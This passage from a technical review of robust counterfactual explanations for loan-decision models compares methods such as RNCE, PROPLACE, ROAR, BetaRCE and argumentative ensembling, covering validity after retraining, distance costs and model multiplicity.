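| Give Me Some Credit | 0.058 | 1.24 | 0.059 | 2.08 |
| HELOC | 0.057 | 1.04 | 0.044 | 2.48 |

On two datasets, PROPLACE's gain in plausibility was free. On HELOC it cost about 30% more distance, and on Adult nearly twice as much.

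### Is ROAR a fair baseline?

ROAR's results clearly depend a great deal on implementation and tuning, so no single comparison with it should carry much weight. In the HELOC table, its advice was an average distance of 0.454 from the applicant, almost 15 times as far as iterative MILP's. In the PROPLACE experiments on the same dataset, the distance was 0.109, only about 2.5 times as far as iterative MILP's, and 98% of ROAR's advice survived retraining. In the AAAI paper, which used default settings, ROAR's advice on the diabetes data was fairly close to the applicant at 0.078, but just 14% of it survived.

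Some of ROAR's cost is due to its search. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, compared it with an algorithm that provably finds the best robust recourse for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression. They measured a "price", which is the worst-case loss plus the weighted distance. With the same limit on the change in each weight, ROAR's price was between 5% and 106% above the optimum on a German credit dataset, and between 2 and 21 times the optimum on small business loans. The proof of optimality doesn't extend to neural networks, but the results suggest that the cost of robustness is often much lower than ROAR's performance implies.

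### Paying for more robustness than necessary

Doubling δ on the HELOC data put iterative MILP's counterfactuals about 60% farther from the applicants' original inputs and RNCE's nearly 90% farther. Validity after retraining was already 100%, so the applicants gained only a guarantee covering larger model shifts. In tests by Ganesh and colleagues, stronger robustness settings could also keep widening the gap in burden between demographic groups after validity had stopped improving.

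They also argue that a limit on parameter changes generally allows models that perform badly. A bank wouldn't deploy those models, but a Δ-robust counterfactual must still be valid for them, which means extra work for the applicant. This seems to me a good reason to keep δ as small as the bank's retraining history allows.

### What it takes to run these methods

*RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025), which Toni did not co-author, presents an open-source library that gives nine robust methods a common interface. Its example uses the 34-feature ionosphere dataset, a network with eight hidden neurons and a δ of 0.005. RNCE and PROPLACE both reached 100% Δ-robustness, in 4 and 13 seconds respectively, and their explanations were almost equally far from the inputs. Iterative MILP took 138 seconds and reached only 64.8%. The library ran each method with default settings, so Iterative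 MILP might have done better with a longer search, but RNCE and PROPLACE rule out this kind of failure whenever a robust training point exists.

Iterative MILP can be faster than RNCE. In the journal article, iterative MILP took 13 seconds to produce counterfactuals for 20 HELOC applicants at δ = 0.02, and RNCE with line search took 44. At δ = 0.04, iterative MILP took 19 seconds and RNCE took more than 11 minutes. Fewer training points are robust at a larger δ, so RNCE has to check more neighbours before one passes, and each check requires solving an optimisation problem.

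A bank with many applicants can save most of this time by checking every training point once and storing the robust ones. For about 15,500 people in the Adult data, this cut RNCE's total time from 22 minutes to one minute, and the initial checks took nearly all of that minute. The bank would have to repeat the checks for each new model.

All of these methods require access to the model's parameters, and RNCE and PROPLACE also need the training data. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe their approach as mainly for expert users such as model developers. A rejected applicant or an outside adviser couldn't use it without the bank's cooperation. The experiments cover only tabular data and small models, with one hidden layer in the AAAI paper and two in the journal article and the PROPLACE paper. They don't show that the methods would be practical for much larger networks.

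Features that people can't change are another difficulty. A bank can't advise an applicant to become younger, but the nearest robust training point may well be a younger person. PROPLACE's optimisation problem can include a constraint that holds age fixed, but this rules out most of the robust training points that its guarantee of finding an answer relies on. The guarantee then requires a robust training point that matches the applicant on every fixed feature, which the bank is less likely to have as it fixes more features.

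## Do the guarantees help when a model is retrained from scratch or several models disagree?

A proof of Δ-robustness covers the bank's next model only if no parameter changes by more than δ. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) object to measuring model change this way because a network's parameters can change drastically while its decisions on realistic inputs stay almost the same.

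The two-neuron network from earlier can illustrate this. Its first output is y₀ = max(0, x₀ − x₁). If someone multiplies the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the output becomes

y₀ = 0.1 × max(0, 10x₀ − 10x₁)

which is the same as before for every input. But a weight of 1 has become 10, so by the group's measure the two networks are 9 apart. Swapping the two hidden neurons also leaves the outputs unchanged, and it moves some weights by 2.

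Raising δ doesn't help. Once δ reaches 1, Δ includes a network that sends both neurons' values to the second output and nothing to the first. That network never gives class 0 the higher score, so no counterfactual for class 0 can be Δ-robust. Any Δ large enough to include the harmless rescaling also includes this network.

Trained networks have the same problem. In a small diagnostic test, Kostrzewa and Zięba estimated δ from networks trained from different starting weights. They got 0.62–0.71 on breast cancer data and 0.89–0.96 on diabetes data, roughly 80 to 100 times the values from short incremental updates. With δ this large, AP∆S found no counterfactual for any input they tried.

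### Limiting the predictions instead

Hamman and colleagues propose a guarantee for what they call "naturally-occurring" model change. They treat the new model M as random and let its parameters move any distance, but place three conditions on its outputs:

- At each input x, the average output over all possible new models equals the old model's output, m(x).
- No model's output changes faster than a fixed rate γ as the input moves.
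- For inputs that resemble the data, the output varies little from one new model to another.

To assess a counterfactual x, they sample k points xᵢ from a normal distribution around it, with standard deviation σ, and calculate its "stability":

R(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ [m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖]

Stability is high when the old model confidently accepts the points around x. Their theorem states that the new model's output at x is at least R(x) − ε with a probability of at least

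1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γₘ + γ)²σ²))

where γₘ is the old model's own maximum rate of change. If R(x) − ε is at least 0.5, the counterfactual should remain valid with high probability.

The proof has two steps. First, the new model's output at x can't be far below its outputs at nearby points, because γ limits how fast it changes. Second, the new model's average output over those points should be close to the old model's. The second step needs a further assumption, that every possible new model's average output around x is within some ε′ of the old model's, where ε′ is less than half of ε. For a fixed ε, the probability approaches 1 as k grows, whichever new model the bank ends up with. The probability therefore measures only the risk of an unlucky sample of points, because the assumption already excludes any retraining that changes the average output around x by more than ε′.

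In practice γ is often unknown, so Hamman and colleagues replace γ‖x − xᵢ‖ with |m(x) − m(xᵢ)| in their experiments. This version lacks the same guarantee but works well as a heuristic. On HELOC, they retrained 50 networks from new starting weights. The closest counterfactuals remained valid 39% of the time, compared with 98% for those adjusted to have high stability. The adjustment also raised the average L1 distance from 0.40 to 1.02.

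They also prove that no counterfactual is safe from a "targeted" change. For any counterfactual, somebody could design a model that agrees with the old one almost everywhere but rejects that point. Δ-robustness does protect against deliberate changes, as long as they stay within δ.

The Imperial group largely concedes the objection. In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues cite Hamman and colleagues and agree that it is "unrealistic" to bound the parameter changes when a bank retrains from scratch, so in that case they tune δ on retrained models. The tuning probably works because a counterfactual that withstands every small shift must lie some way inside the acceptance region, where retrained models are more likely to agree.

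### Testing every method on the same changes

Kostrzewa and Zięba's 2026 comparison is independent of both groups. They trained five base networks on each of four datasets. From each base network they made 25 changed models for each of eight kinds of change, 4,000 in total. They generated counterfactuals with six robust methods and two standard ones, and tested each base network's counterfactuals on all the changed models made from it. They also measured how many test predictions each kind of change altered.

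| Kind of change | Predictions altered |
|---|---|
| Retraining on a random resample of the data (bootstrap) | 4.92% |
| Different architecture | 4.69% |
| New starting weights | 4.57% |
| Flipping 1–10% of the training labels | 3.69% |
| Different training settings | 3.10% |
| Adding training data | 2.18% |
| Removing 1–10% of the training data | 1.87% |
| Random parameter changes of up to 0.05 | 0.95% |

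Bounded parameter changes, the kind that Δ-robustness covers, altered fewer predictions than the other kinds of model change. A method that handles them well can still do badly on the others. On the breast cancer data, 94% of AP∆S's counterfactuals remained valid after bounded changes, but only 16% after a change of architecture and 11% with new starting weights.

This failure may be due more to the size of δ than to the type of guarantee. Kostrzewa and Zięba set δ for AP∆S by briefly updating each base network on reserved data. The breast cancer dataset had only 57 reserved records, enough for eight training steps that each move a parameter by at most about 0.001, so δ was below 0.008. The wine quality and HELOC datasets had more than ten times as many reserved records, which gave a δ of 0.03 to 0.05. On these datasets, about 95% of AP∆S's counterfactuals remained valid on average over all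 eight kinds of change. The datasets differ in other ways too, but this result fits the Imperial group's view that a well-chosen δ can produce counterfactuals that remain valid after retraining.

RNCE's validity never fell below 95% for any kind of change on any dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the models, not to RNCE's proof. They set RNCE's δ to 0.005, so the proof covered only the smaller of the random parameter changes and none of the changes in architecture. They warn that a different way of retraining could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without contradicting the proof.

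### How much comes from choosing real data points?

RNCE returns training points, which tend to lie in regions where models agree. If it has no model shifts to guard against and doesn't use line search, it returns the nearest training point that the model accepts. Kostrzewa and Zięba's nearest-neighbour baseline therefore shows roughly how RNCE would perform without its robustness check. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that remained valid, averaged over all eight kinds of change, with the average distance in brackets. Distances are comparable only within a dataset.

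| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.6% (0.45) | 60.2% (0.31) | 52.1% (0.44) |
| AP∆S | 58.5% (0.69) | 83.5% (0.28) | 95.7% (0.24) | 94.7% (0.36) |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.8% (1.55) | 85.9% (1.20) | 82.0% (0.72) | 83.1% (0.86) |
| RNCE | 98.5% (1.57) | 97.9% (1.34) | 98.9% (0.86) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% (1.86) | 99.3% (1.13) | 97.1% (0.53) | 97.8% (0.92) |
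| RobX, balanced | 99.9% (1.92) | 100.0% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100.0% (0.96) |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% (2.62) | 100.0% (2.32) | 100.0% (1.30) | 100.0% (1.37) |

The nearest-neighbour baseline already achieved more than half of RNCE's advantage over the Wachter method, probably in part because the nearest training point is usually much farther from the input than a Wachter counterfactual. The robustness check clearly helps too. It eliminated 71–95% of the baseline's remaining failures and added only 1–19% to the distance.

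A method without a proof can also provide this benefit. RobX, which Dutta and colleagues designed for tree-based models, samples points around a candidate and subtracts the standard deviation of the model's outputs from their mean. If the result is too low, it moves the candidate towards a training point that passes. Hamman and colleagues built their stability measure on this work. With a moderate threshold, RobX was slightly more reliable than RNCE on every dataset. Its distances were about the same as RNCE's on three datasets and 22% greater on the breast cancer data. The strict threshold led to much larger changes, 43% larger on HELOC, with almost no gain in reliability.

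The nearest-neighbour baseline did much worse in Hamman and colleagues' own experiments. On HELOC, only 51% of its counterfactuals remained valid with new starting weights, and a stability test raised this to 84%. Hamman and colleagues used four times as many neurons per layer as Kostrzewa and Zięba and trained for a fixed 50 passes through the data, whereas Kostrzewa and Zięba stopped when validation performance stopped improving. Either difference could explain the gap, which supports the warning that good results under one retraining procedure may not carry over to another.

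BetaRCE, by Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, takes the retraining procedure into account. The user describes which future models are possible, and BetaRCE samples whole models from that description to estimate a lower bound on the probability that a counterfactual will remain valid. It doesn't use parameter distance, so the models can have different architectures. In the comparison, it used 32 bootstrap models, and the validity of its counterfactuals stayed above 91% for every kind of change. This seems a better fit than Δ-robustness for a bank that retrains from scratch and knows how it will do so. However, the bank has to train the extra models, and the reliability of the guarantee depends on how accurately the bank describes the possible future models.

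### Several models at once

Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2023), in *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)*, consider a bank that uses three equally good models together, two of which reject an applicant while the third accepts. The usual solution is a majority vote, which rejects the applicant but doesn't determine what advice to give. Since the models already exist, the bank can run each counterfactual through all of them without having to choose a δ.

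Earlier in 2023, Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani had proposed searching for a single counterfactual that is provably valid on all the models. Such a counterfactual may not exist, or may take the applicant more effort to reach. Jiang and colleagues instead start with one counterfactual per model and select a group of models and counterfactuals that are consistent with one another.

They do this with computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents conflicting information as arguments that attack or support each other. Each model and each counterfactual is an argument, and the rules are:

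1. A model and its own counterfactual support each other.
2. Two models attack each other if they disagree about the applicant.
3. A model and a counterfactual attack each other if the counterfactual isn't valid on that model.
4. If the bank ranks its models, for instance by accuracy or simplicity, a lower-ranked model or its counterfactual can't attack a higher-ranked one.

An acceptable group contains no conflicts, direct or through a supporter, and counters every attack from outside with an attack of its own. The method picks the largest such group. When the bank has no ranking, this amounts to finding the largest set of models that give the applicant the same decision and whose advice works under every model in the set.

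### A case with three models

Suppose an applicant earns £50,000 and models A, B and C all reject them. A requires an income of £54,000, B requires £55,000 and C requires £60,000. A's counterfactual is £55,000, B's is £56,000 and C's is £61,000.

A and B accept each other's counterfactuals, but C rejects both, so C conflicts with A and B even though all three reject the applicant. The acceptable groups are A and B with their counterfactuals, and C with its own. The method picks the first group because it is larger, and the bank advises the applicant to reach £55,000 or £56,000.

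This is easier for the applicant than £61,000, but £61,000 would have satisfied all three models. The method discards £61,000 because a counterfactual can only be selected together with its own model, and C conflicts with the others. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with the same pattern of conflicts. It also considers a looser rule that allows the group of A, B and £61,000, but the method still selects A and B with their own counterfactuals because that group has four members instead of three.

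Suppose that C accepts the applicant, while A and B reject them and B also rejects A's counterfactual. No two models are compatible, so each forms its own group. The three groups are equal in size, so one is chosen at random under the definition. The applicant has a one in three chance of acceptance even though two of the three models reject them. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues broke such ties in favour of the majority.

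This is partly reasonable, because two models that reject an applicant but disagree about what the applicant should change may have different reasons for the rejection, which makes it less convincing. But if two accurate models both predict a default, their agreement is still evidence of risk. Whether their counterfactuals conflict also depends partly on the program that generated them, which has nothing to do with the applicant's finances.

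### Which properties hold, and at what cost

Jiang and colleagues list six properties that a solution should have. They compare their method with two simpler extensions of majority voting. One returns the counterfactuals of all the models in the majority, and the other returns only those valid on every model in the majority.

| Property | All majority counterfactuals | Only those valid for the whole majority | Argumentative ensembling |
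|---|---|---|---|
| Selects at least one model and one counterfactual | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selects more than one model | With three or more models | With three or more models | Under a condition |
| Selected models agree about the applicant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision follows the majority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every selected counterfactual is valid on every selected model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selects a counterfactual exactly when it selects its model | Yes | No | Yes |

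The condition in the second row is that some top-ranked model and another model make the same prediction for the applicant, and that each model's counterfactual is also valid for the other.

Jiang and colleagues trained 150 neural networks on each of three datasets and drew random sets of 10, 20 or 30. With the first simple extension, a counterfactual from one majority model was valid on only 53–76% of the others on average. The second found no counterfactual for 34–70% of inputs. Argumentative ensembling always returned a counterfactual that was valid on all the selected models, and without a ranking its decision matched the majority's for at least 94% of inputs.

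Accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of majority voting on HELOC and COMPAS, which fits their description of the loss as minimal. On a German credit dataset with 30 models, however, it fell from 71.0% to 68.3%. Ranking the models by accuracy brought it back to 71.1%, but the ranking used the same test inputs as the final measurement, so some of the improvement came from that overlap.

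The 100% validity figure also covers only the selected models, and the method can leave out most of the models. On COMPAS with 30 models and no ranking, it kept about nine on average, and the advice may fail on the other 21. The method selects models again for each input, so an applicant who returns with a higher income could face a different group. To keep its advice valid, the bank would have to record which models were selected the first time and reuse them.
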